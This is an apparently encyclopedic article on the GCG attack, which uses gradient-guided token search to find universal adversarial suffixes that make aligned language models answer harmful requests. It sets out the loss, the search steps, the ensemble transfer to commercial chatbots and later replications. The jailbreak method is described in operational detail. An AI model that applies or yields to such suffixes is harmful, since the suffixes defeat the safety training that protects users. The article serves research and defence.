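# Universal adversarial suffixes: the GCG attack on aligned language models

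## Adversarial examples in images and text before July 2023

A universal adversarial suffix is a short string of text that, added to the end of many different requests, makes a language model answer them even though it was trained to refuse. The string usually reads as nonsense and is found by automated search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Strings found on small open models also worked on the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, though at very different rates. GCG drew on a decade of research into tiny changes that fool image classifiers, and on a smaller body of work on searching for text that steers a language model.

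### Language models and refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. Anyone who can run the model and read these probabilities can therefore calculate how likely the model is to open its reply with a given phrase, even one it would almost never produce.

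A chatbot application places the user's message between fixed markers that separate the speakers' turns. The user can change the message but not the markers. One of these markers comes last in the model's input before it replies, which later made automated attacks harder.

A model trained only on internet text tends to reproduce the abuse and prejudice in that text, and it follows instructions poorly. Developers therefore train it further with instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that human judges prefer. After this training, the opening words of a refusal become the likely continuation of a harmful request. Researchers call such a model "aligned", a narrow use of a word that can cover any effort to fit AI systems to human values.

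### Small changes that fool image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model makes an error it would not otherwise make. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce that label. They succeeded with every image on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. One network labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise was far less damaging. Handwritten digits under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, whereas the adversarial digits were always misclassified.

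What makes these changes cheap to find is the gradient, a list of numbers, one per pixel, giving the rate at which the classifier's error rises as that pixel's value rises. Developers use the same calculation in training, where they adjust the network's internal weights to lower the error. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the attack down to a single step:

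change = ε × sign(gradient)

Every pixel's brightness changes by the same small amount ε, increasing where the gradient is positive and decreasing where it is negative. With ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, handwritten digits were still easy to read, but a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered test images wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that this step works because neural networks behave linearly enough for many invisible pixel changes to add up to one large change in the output. In a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the step shifts the output by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The shift grows with n, even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

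Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which an attacker has only with white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, but may still be able to fool the model with adversarial examples made for a different one. Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they also fool other networks, including networks with a different number of layers or trained on different images. Across the pairs of digit classifiers they compared, the share of altered images that transferred ranged from 2% to 87%.

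Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, turned transfer into a black-box attack. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records its answers, trains a substitute model on them, and then makes adversarial examples against the substitute, whose weights are known. With 800 queries, the attack made a classifier hosted by Amazon mislabel 96.19% of the altered inputs and one hosted by Google mislabel 88.94%. Any wrong label counted as a success. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2017 study of large image models, which found that examples aimed at one particular wrong label rarely produced that label on another model. Making a chatbot comply with a specific request looks closer to this harder case.

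The attacks described so far required a new calculation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would work on nearly all images. Their procedure goes through a set of training images, updating one perturbation as it goes. Whenever the perturbation fails to fool the classifier on an image, the procedure computes the smallest extra change that would succeed, adds it, and shrinks the total to a fixed size limit if necessary. Under a limit that kept the changes almost imperceptible, the finished perturbations altered the label of 78% to 94% of images not used in the calculation, depending on the network. They also transferred in part to other networks, where they changed between 39% and 74% of labels.

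### Why text was harder

An attacker can adjust a pixel's value slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but can only change a token by replacing it with a different one, because tokens have no intermediate values.

Text is made of discrete tokens, but inside the model each token becomes an embedding, a long list of numbers that can vary continuously. An attacker with white-box access can optimize those numbers just like pixels, but the result usually matches no text anyone could type. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) used *adversarial training* of this kind, making small changes to word embeddings to make a text classifier more reliable. The paper states that the changed embedding "does not map to any word" and for that reason does not present the method as a defence against attackers.

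Rounding optimized embeddings to the nearest real tokens does not solve this problem. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) describes how these embeddings tend to lie nearest to seemingly irrelevant tokens. The paper also hypothesizes that, for any text, some set of embeddings rounds to that text yet steers the model to do a quite different task almost as well as the best embeddings for that task. If so, one cannot reliably infer what embeddings do from the tokens nearest to them.

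The remaining option is to search over the tokens themselves. A string of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^128 possible values. Trying every single-token swap in an existing string would still take about 320,000 runs of the model for each step of the search.

### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient to choose character swaps, so the input was always real text. It attacked classifiers that read text letter by letter. These models receive each letter as a row of slots, one for each character in the alphabet, with a 1 in the slot for the current letter and 0 in all the others. Replacing "a" with "b" means subtracting 1 from the first slot and adding 1 to the second. The gradient has an entry for every slot, so the estimated effect of the swap is the entry for "b" minus the entry for "a". Running the model forward once and backward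 once, to compute the gradient, gives estimates for every possible swap at every position.

The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the slope measured at the current letter holds over the full distance of a swap. It was still accurate enough for attacking character-level classifiers. In one news item, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". Swapping whole words was less successful. An attack on a film-review classifier has to preserve the opinion in the review, because otherwise the new label may be correct. Under rules meant to ensure this, Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool a word-level classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

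Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, avoided that restriction by adding tokens to the original text without changing it. Following the work on images, they looked for a single string, which they called a trigger, to use on any input. Their search averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, uses it to rank replacement tokens for each position in the trigger, and keeps the triggers that do best when the model is run on the batch.

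Adding a single word cut one model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on sentence pairs where one sentence follows from the other. The added words also worked on a model that was not used to find them. The drop was partly due to the training data, in which certain words appeared mostly in sentences with one label, and the effective triggers were words of this kind. Accuracy fell much less on pairs of contradictory sentences, by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points. In a separate test on question-answering models, searching for triggers on two models at once improved transfer to other models for most types of question.

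Wallace and colleagues also attacked a model that writes text, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They searched for a string that made racist statements more likely and found a six-token trigger. Of 100 outputs that followed it, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement, and the rate was 58% on a version three times as large. This was already close to the 2023 attack, with the large difference that GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse anything.

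*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) adapted the trigger search to measure what language models had learned, rather than to attack them. Because badly worded prompts could make models seem to know less than they did, it searched for strings that raise the probability of the correct answer. At each step, the method takes one position in the string, uses the gradient to shortlist the most promising replacement tokens, runs the model on each of them, and keeps the best. Since the model is run on every shortlisted token, the gradient only has to get a good one somewhere on the list. GCG keeps this design but draws its candidates from all positions in the string at once.

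The strings that AutoPrompt found were mostly incoherent, but they worked better as prompts than hand-written ones. When classifying film reviews, RoBERTa reached 85.2% accuracy with a hand-written prompt and 91.4% with the best automatic one. For BERT, an older model, the figures were 63.2% and 82.3%.

### The state of the evidence in June 2023

By early 2023, people had written many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get aligned chatbots to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. They wrote these by hand, using role-play and other tricks similar to those used to deceive people. Automated search was still less effective at finding jailbreaks. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested how large the difference was.

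They used two search methods. ARCA, from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023), is related to AutoPrompt but improves the gradient estimate by averaging it over several random tokens. GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), optimizes continuous probabilities over tokens, then derives tokens from them. Each method could alter up to 30 tokens in the user's message to elicit a reply containing a chosen toxic word. To make the search manageable, Carlini and colleagues targeted only the opening of the reply, because they had observed that a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue that way. The table gives the attack success rates when the added tokens came after the user's question.

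| Model | Safety training | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | No | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 8% | 1% |

Vicuna is a version of Meta's LaMA fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, from which it learned to refuse some requests. The attacks may have failed on Vicuna because this training had made it robust, or because they were too weak to find weaknesses that existed. To distinguish between these explanations, Carlini and colleagues built a set of problems with known solutions. They placed up to a million short token sequences in front of Wikipedia passages, ran them through GPT-2, and noted which rare outputs resulted. When they tried both search methods on these problems, ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. Because the outputs were harmless and GPT-2 is not an aligned model, the test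 could not show that Vicuna was vulnerable, but it did show that a failed search was poor evidence of safety.

Some chatbots accept images along with text, and an attacker can optimize an image pixel by pixel, as in earlier adversarial attacks on image models. Carlini and colleagues attacked three open systems of this type, including one built on Vicuna, and produced the toxic output they wanted in every case.

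Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, reached a similar result the same month, and their attack was universal. They optimized one image to raise the probability of 66 hateful sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful requests, many on subjects unrelated to those sentences. For requests concerning violence and crime, compliance rose from 50% with an ordinary picture to 84% with the optimized one. The 50% baseline shows how loosely some of these open models were aligned. They also used AutoPrompt's search to optimize a 32-token string for the same objective. This text attack took about 12 times as much computation and did worse in every category of request. On violence and crime, it reduced compliance from 50% to 24%.

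Neither group concluded from this that text was safe. Qi and colleagues noted that better methods of searching over tokens might narrow the gap. Carlini and colleagues formally conjectured that a stronger search over text might get harmful replies out of a model trained to refuse. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the GCG paper, which appeared the following month.

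## How GCG finds a suffix, and how well it worked on open models

Zou and colleagues posted their paper on 27 July 2023 and revised it that December. GCG combines three elements, all of which had precedents. First, it optimizes the suffix to make the model begin its reply affirmatively, rather than to produce a complete harmful answer. Second, it searches greedily, using gradients to shortlist token swaps and then running the model to test them, much as AutoPrompt did. Third, it can optimize one suffix over several requests and several models at once, which makes the suffix more likely to work on others.

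Since the changes to earlier methods were small, Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had built such an attack before. They guessed that research on text attacks had concentrated on fooling classifiers, where the altered text must still have the same correct label. Attacks on chatbots avoid this constraint, since no string added to a harmful request should make the model answer it.

### The loss

Take "Write a poem about rain" as a harmless stand-in for a request that an aligned model refuses. The target is an opening that agrees and restates the request: "Sure, here is a poem about rain". The suffix comes after the request in the user's message, and the search tries to make the target as likely as possible by lowering this loss:

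L = −log p(target | prompt)

The prompt is everything the model reads before it replies, including the request, the suffix and the application's markers. If a target has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole target is their product, 0.36. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that product, about 1.02. The tokens contribute 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11 to the loss, so the first is the main obstacle. Raising its probability to 0.9 would cut the loss to 0.43.

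Because the loss is logarithmic, the search can measure progress even while the target is almost impossible. Moving from one chance in a million to one in 100,000 lowers the loss by 2.3, as much as moving from 10% to certainty. A loss below 0.69 means the whole target has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens must then also have a probability above one half, so a program that always picks the most likely token will write the full target.

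Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of a harmful reply, relying on the tendency Carlini and colleagues had observed for a model that starts such a reply to continue it. A full answer would make a poor target because the attacker would have to write it first, and many other answers would serve just as well. The opening restates the request to tie it to the subject. "Sure" alone would be too loose a target, because a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely. The loss doesn't measure anything after the opening, so a suffix can reach a very low loss and still produce a useless reply.

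### One step of the search

Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account for general readers, describe starting from a row of exclamation marks, which hardly affects the probability of the target. In the paper's experiments the suffix was 20 tokens long. Each step of the search changes one of them:

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss. As in HotFlip, this gives an estimate, for every position in the suffix, of how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood there.
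2. At each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. It draws 512 candidates at random. Each is the current suffix with a single swap, at a random position, to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on every candidate, computes the exact loss, and makes the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The best candidate replaces the old suffix even if its loss is higher, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

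With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single swaps. The shortlists cut this to 5,120, and the program tests a tenth of those at each step. Over the 500 steps that Zou and colleagues used, it runs 256,000 tests, fewer than trying every swap once would take. The search is still slow. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of attacks on language models and defences against them, reports 20 minutes per suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, separate suffixes for 100 requests take about 33 hours.

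AutoPrompt works on one position at a time, so its shortlist for each step holds 256 swaps, while GCG's holds 5,120 across all positions. If the best available swap is at the seventh position, GCG can find it at any step, but AutoPrompt cannot make it until that position comes up. Zou and colleagues called searching all positions at once a "seemingly minor change" and were surprised by how much it improved the results for the same number of tests.

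### One suffix for many requests

To make a suffix universal, the program optimizes it on several requests, each with its own target. It scales the requests' gradients to a common length, so that no single request dominates, and adds them to build one set of shortlists. It then picks the candidate with the lowest total loss across the requests.

The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests and found that adding them gradually worked better than starting with the full set. Each candidate suffix needs a separate run for every request in use, so the total could approach 25 times that of a single-request search, or 6.4 million runs.

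GCG can also add gradients from different models, provided that the models divide text into the same tokens. Corresponding entries in their gradients then refer to the same token swap, even if the models differ in size. Zou and colleagues used this method to build the suffixes they tried on commercial chatbots.

### AdvBench and the results on two open models

Existing collections of adversarial text tested narrow tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, so Zou and colleagues made their own, AdvBench. Half of it is 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, each of which the attacker must make the model output exactly. The other half is 500 harmful requests, which the paper calls behaviours, and any real attempt by the model to comply counts as a success. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 requests by hand, then had a model without safety training generate more, showing it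 five examples at a time.

The researchers attacked Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with much more safety training. The 20 optimized tokens made up the user's whole message in the tests on exact strings, and were added to the end of the user's message in the tests on requests. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | A new suffix for each request | One suffix, on the 25 requests used to find it | The same suffix, on 100 other requests |
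|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

Zou and colleagues also tried GBDA and PEZ, which optimizes embeddings while repeatedly rounding them to real tokens. Neither method got a model to output any of the target strings exactly, and neither succeeded on more than 11% of harmful requests. These failures fit what Carlini and colleagues had found a month earlier, that the available search methods were too weak to show whether a model was safe.

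AutoPrompt already got Vicuna to comply with nearly every request, so GCG's advantage on that model appears only on the exact strings. On Llama-2, GCG did better on every task. The exact strings are the firmest evidence that GCG searches better, because checking whether the output matches takes no judgement.

The 84% success rate on other requests is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from one suffix, so it shows that a strong universal suffix for Llama-2 exists but not how reliably GCG finds one. Oddly, this suffix also did much better than suffixes made for individual requests, which worked 56% of the time. *HarmBench* found only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench after removing requests that asked for the same thing in different words. The 100 test requests must therefore have included many near-duplicates, and some probably restated requests from the 25 used in the search.

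The content that AdvBench asks for is often easy to find elsewhere. One of the *HarmBench* researchers picked 20 AdvBench requests at random and could satisfy half of them in ten minutes of searching Google. A success on AdvBench shows that the model failed to refuse, not that its reply gave anyone a new ability to do harm.

### How researchers score success

Zou and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" to carry it out, and said that judging this might require a human. Many later researchers have used a simpler rule. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, follows Zou and colleagues in checking each reply against a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counts any reply that contains none of them as a success.

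This rule wrongly counts a reply that complies but adds that the act is illegal as a refusal, because "illegal" is on the list. It also wrongly counts a reply that wanders off the subject as a success. The second error matters for GCG in particular, since its loss rewards only an agreeable opening. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply that agreed to give dangerous instructions and then supplied a recipe for a sauce.

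Wan and colleagues scored the same GCG outputs in several ways to see how much the measured success rate depended on the method. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat and the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AdvBench requests, and one researcher labelled all 1,040 replies by hand, finding 48 successes. Phrase matching found 41 of these but wrongly counted another 27 replies as successes. For Llama-2 alone, phrase matching gave a success rate of 6.7%, compared with 4.2% from hand labelling.

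The choice of judge could change which model looked safer. Hand labels put the two models about equal, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The *HarmBench* classifier gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The moderation tool processed each reply without the request, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned weapons. The hand labels are one person's judgement under one written standard, so they are only a reference point.

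Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how a judge's errors distort a success rate:

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and f is the share of failures it counts by mistake. For phrase matching in the test by Wan and colleagues, t was about 85% and f about 2.7%. Phrase matching still overstated the total because there were about 20 failures for every success, so it wrongly counted more failures than it missed successes. With the same t and f, it would understate a true rate of 50% as 44%. There is no standard correction because both error rates depend on the model and the attack.

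*HarmBench* found that success rates based on phrase matching could change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model generated before scoring. Earlier papers had not standardized this number.

The number of attempts also affects the reported success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that reported 89% success on Llama-2-13B-Chat for its own method and 31% for GCG. The paper sampled 392 replies to each request for its own method and counted a success if any was harmful. For GCG, it sampled one reply to each request, using the suffix from the last step of the search. A model that gives a harmful reply 1% of the time has a 98% chance of giving at least one in 392 attempts. A closer comparison would have tried 392 suffixes from different steps of GCG's search.

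### Later measurements on open models

*HarmBench* repeated the comparison with 200 new requests and a classifier trained to recognize attempts to comply. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded for 90.0% of requests when each had its own suffix, and for 85.2% with a universal suffix. These rates are close to the originals, though Vicuna complied with 21.5% of the requests with no attack at all. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every request when asked directly, and GCG's rates on it were 34.5% and 20.0%, well below the original 56% and 84%. The universal suffix also did worse than the individual ones on Llama-2, reversing the original order. GCG still beat AutoPrompt, which reached 75.5% on Vicuna and 17.0% on Llama-2. Because the requests, the scoring and parts of the code all changed, it is unclear from these figures which change caused the drop on Llama-2.

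Faulty code can also make GCG look weaker than it is. The search works on tokens, but a user can only send text, and the model may divide that text differently. If the search places the tokens "play" and "ing" side by side, the model may read them as the single token "playing". Most programs check for this inside the suffix but not where it meets the request or the application's markers. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks, checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 GCG runs, this check caught 2% more unusable candidates than existing checks did, and at least one in 94% of runs. Combined with other tokenization fixes, it raised success rates by up to 28% on some models, with no other change to the attack or the model.

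The size of the search probably matters more than either of these. Wan and colleagues measured 4.2% on Llama-2 using 100 steps with 64 candidates each. That is 6,400 tests per suffix, a fortieth of the original number. Even phrase matching gave only 6.7%, so stricter scoring cannot explain most of the gap from 56%. Wan and colleagues wanted to compare judges and did not present their result as a measure of GCG's full strength.

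Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested GCG on three newer models. They scored the replies both by refusal phrases and with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as judge, and averaged over ten runs. These are their results on AdvBench:

| Model | Parameters | Refusal phrases | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 93.3% | 62.6% |
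| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | Not used | 4.0% |

On the smallest model, phrase matching must have counted as successes at least four-fifths of the replies that GPT-4o considered harmless, compared with under 3% of the failures in the test by Wan and colleagues. A likely reason is that when an attack fails, a model with strong safety training refuses in stock phrases, while a very small one often writes something useless. Phrase matching did not work on GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers and seldom uses the listed phrases.

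Tan and colleagues' data cannot establish their conclusion that GCG becomes less effective as models grow, or their suggestion that larger models are harder to search. They ran 200 steps with 100 candidates each, about a thirteenth of the original number of tests, which may be enough for a small model but too few for a large one. The three models also come from different developers (Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI) and differ in their safety training and in whether they reason before answering. When Tan and colleagues replaced AdvBench with requests for harmful computer code, GCG's success on GPT-OSS-20B rose to 12.3%, so part of the model's resistance depended on the kind of request.

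*HarmBench* offers better evidence on how size affects robustness because it compares models from the same family. GCG suffixes optimized separately for each request succeeded on 34.5% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, 28.0% against the 13-billion version and 36.0% against the 70-billion version. Across six families and four attacks, *HarmBench* found no link between size and robustness within a family, but large differences between families, which it attributes to training.

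In *MechAudit-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran 40 kinds of attack, including GCG, on five recent open models. GPT-OSS-20B was again the hardest to attack, with 18.3% of attacks succeeding overall. The easiest was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, at 48.7%, even though two of the other models, from Alibaba and Meta, were smaller. Most of these attacks do not use GCG's search, so GPT-OSS-20B's resistance is probably due partly to its training, as well as to any difficulty in searching a larger model.

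## Transfer to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and later tests of it

GCG needs a model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could run it on their chatbots. Zou and colleagues had not planned to attack these systems. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the group was discussing its results on Meta's open chatbot when Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and they were surprised when it worked.

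### The transfer experiment

For the full test, Zou and colleagues made three suffixes, using the same 25 requests for each. Two came from separate runs that each used both Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. The third came from a run that added two models from Guanaco, another family of open chatbots. They appended the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT; PaLM-2, the model behind Bard; and two Anthropic models, Claude Instant 1 (which the paper calls Claude 1) and Claude 2. The table gives the attack success rates.

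| Target | No suffix | Best of the three suffixes | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The ensemble counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes works, or if a longer string that joins them does. On GPT-3.5, the longer string alone succeeded on 79.6% of requests, so it accounts for most of the ensemble's advantage there. On GPT-4, it succeeded on only 24.2%, less than the best single suffix, because GPT-4 often failed to interpret the input and returned a request for clarification.

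The PaLM-2 figures are not comparable with the others because Zou and colleagues took one reply per prompt from the OpenAI and Anthropic models but eight from PaLM-2, and counted a success if any of the eight complied. If the eight replies were independent, a rate of 36.1% could mean that a single reply complied between 5% and 36% of the time, depending on how much the requests differed in difficulty.

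The 2.1% figure for Claude 2 represents eight of 388 requests. The paper also shows a harmful reply from Claude 2 near the beginning. To get that reply, the researchers first engaged the chatbot in a word game they had devised by hand, then used the suffix.

The paper reports inconsistent success rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its introduction gives "up to 84%" for both models, while a later passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The results table gives 86.6% and 46.9%, and only the table breaks the rates down by suffix.

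A lower loss on the source models did not always mean better transfer. During the run on four models, success on the commercial models rose for the first half of the search and then declined, although the loss was still falling slowly. Zou and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of overfitting, in which the suffix comes to exploit peculiarities of the source models.

### Disclosure and the companies' responses

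Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic learned of the methods earlier in the week of publication. The researchers expected the exact strings in the paper to stop working because of this disclosure. They withheld some other suffixes.

Zou and colleagues released the method and the code in full. They argued that the techniques were simple, had appeared in similar forms before, and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team". Hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so they thought adding another would do little direct harm for the time being. They expected the risk to grow as developers built systems that act on a language model's output without supervision, and they wanted the weakness to be known before then.

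None of the company statements Metz quotes disputed the result or described a specific fix. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust. Google's spokesman said Bard already had guardrails like those posited in the research, and that Google would continue to improve them.

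A company can block a published suffix without fixing the underlying vulnerability, and it can change a model or its filters without announcing it. It is therefore hard to tell why a suffix fails on a later version of ChatGPT. The more informative follow-up studies have used open models, which stay fixed.

### Tests on open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran the largest early test in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, which they later retitled. They took the three sets of source models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues, optimized three suffixes on each set, and tried them on 13 open models. They judged the replies with Llama Guard, a Meta model that detects harmful content, instead of matching refusal phrases. For each suffix, they reported the success rate with the suffix minus the success rate without it, and counted negative differences as zero.

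Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those found using only Vicuna models had some effect on Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta, the mean gain was zero. Developers had trained these three models on preferences between replies, which came from people or, for Starling, from an AI model. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were generally easier to attack, though one of them, OpenChat-3.5-7B, was also resistant.

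Using the preference-trained models as sources did not help either. Suffixes found on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. Often the search had failed even on the source model. Suffixes optimized on Llama2-13B-Chat had an average gain of only 4 percentage points on that same model. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, so a longer one might have done better.

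They also repeated part of the original single-model experiment on Llama-2, using phrase matching to judge success. The best of three suffixes worked on 59.7% of new requests and the average was 38.0%, compared with 84% for the one suffix in the original paper. Results on this model evidently vary widely from run to run.

Meade and colleagues stress that their findings do not contradict the original measurements. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, although they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They refute the broader belief, which grew out of those measurements, that a suffix found on a few open models can be expected to work on aligned models in general. They claim only that GCG does not reliably find such a suffix, not that none exists.

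Their title uses "universal" for success across models, whereas Zou and colleagues used it for success across requests. On models trained only by imitation, suffixes generalized well across requests. On four such models, suffixes optimized on 25 AdvBench requests had a larger effect on 25 unseen requests than on the original ones. They also worked on requests for hate speech and requests about controversial topics, which were not used in the search.

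In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested transfer among five open models, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The table's rows show where the suffixes came from, and its columns show which model received them.

| Optimized on | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
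| Mistral | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama-2 | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

No suffix from another model worked on Llama-2, which is consistent with the findings of Meade and colleagues. Suffixes found on Llama-2 matched or beat nearly all others on the remaining four models. The rates for Mistral and Vicuna probably overstate transfer, because they include any requests that these loosely aligned models would have answered anyway.

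### The distillation explanation

GPT-3.5 doesn't fit a simple divide between training methods, because OpenAI trained it on preferences too, yet suffixes from Vicuna worked on it. Zou and colleagues suggested that this was because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. Research on image classifiers had found that adversarial examples transfer better between a model and another trained to imitate its outputs, a process called distillation, than between unrelated models. If this explanation is right, the suffixes might have rarely worked on Claude 2 only because none of the source models resembled it, not because Anthropic had made it more robust. Zou and colleagues also noted that Claude's chat interface, unlike its programming interface, seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model.

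The original results only partly fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 was far more vulnerable than GPT-4 to the ensemble, but the better of the two Vicuna suffixes succeeded almost equally often on GPT-3.5 (34.3%) and GPT-4 (34.5%). Subtracting the requests that each model answered with no suffix leaves gains of 32.5 points for GPT-3.5 and 26.5 for GPT-4, a modest difference. When the Guanaco models were added to the search, the success rate on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, which Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations cannot explain. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each setting had only one or two suffixes.

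Zou and colleagues proposed testing this directly by distilling Claude or GPT-4 in the same way and checking whether suffixes found on the distilled model transfer better to the original. They partly ran this test in their revised paper, where suffixes optimized on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes from the other source models. But the published rate is an average over several commercial models, so readers cannot tell from it whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

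Meade and colleagues' data show that training one model to imitate another is not enough for suffixes to transfer between them. They trained a base Llama-2 model on replies from Llama2-7B-Chat. The resulting model refused ordinary harmful requests almost as consistently as the original, but GCG broke it quickly. They tried to transfer suffixes to Llama2-7B-Chat from this model and 20 others, and almost none transferred from any of them.

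Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) present evidence on the other side in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models and measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts, based on how often the two models agreed on which prompts were closest to one another. No pair with high similarity showed weak transfer. They then trained three models to imitate harmless answers from models in other families. After this training, the three models represented prompts more like the models they imitated, and attacks made on them transferred better to those models than attacks made on them before the training.

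That before-and-after comparison is the strongest support for the distillation explanation because it measures the effect of changing the similarity between models. But it covers many kinds of jailbreak, most of them not suffixes, and neither Claude nor GPT-4 served as a teacher. Distillation probably contributed to the high rates on GPT-3.5, but how much is unknown.

### Why one suffix works on many requests

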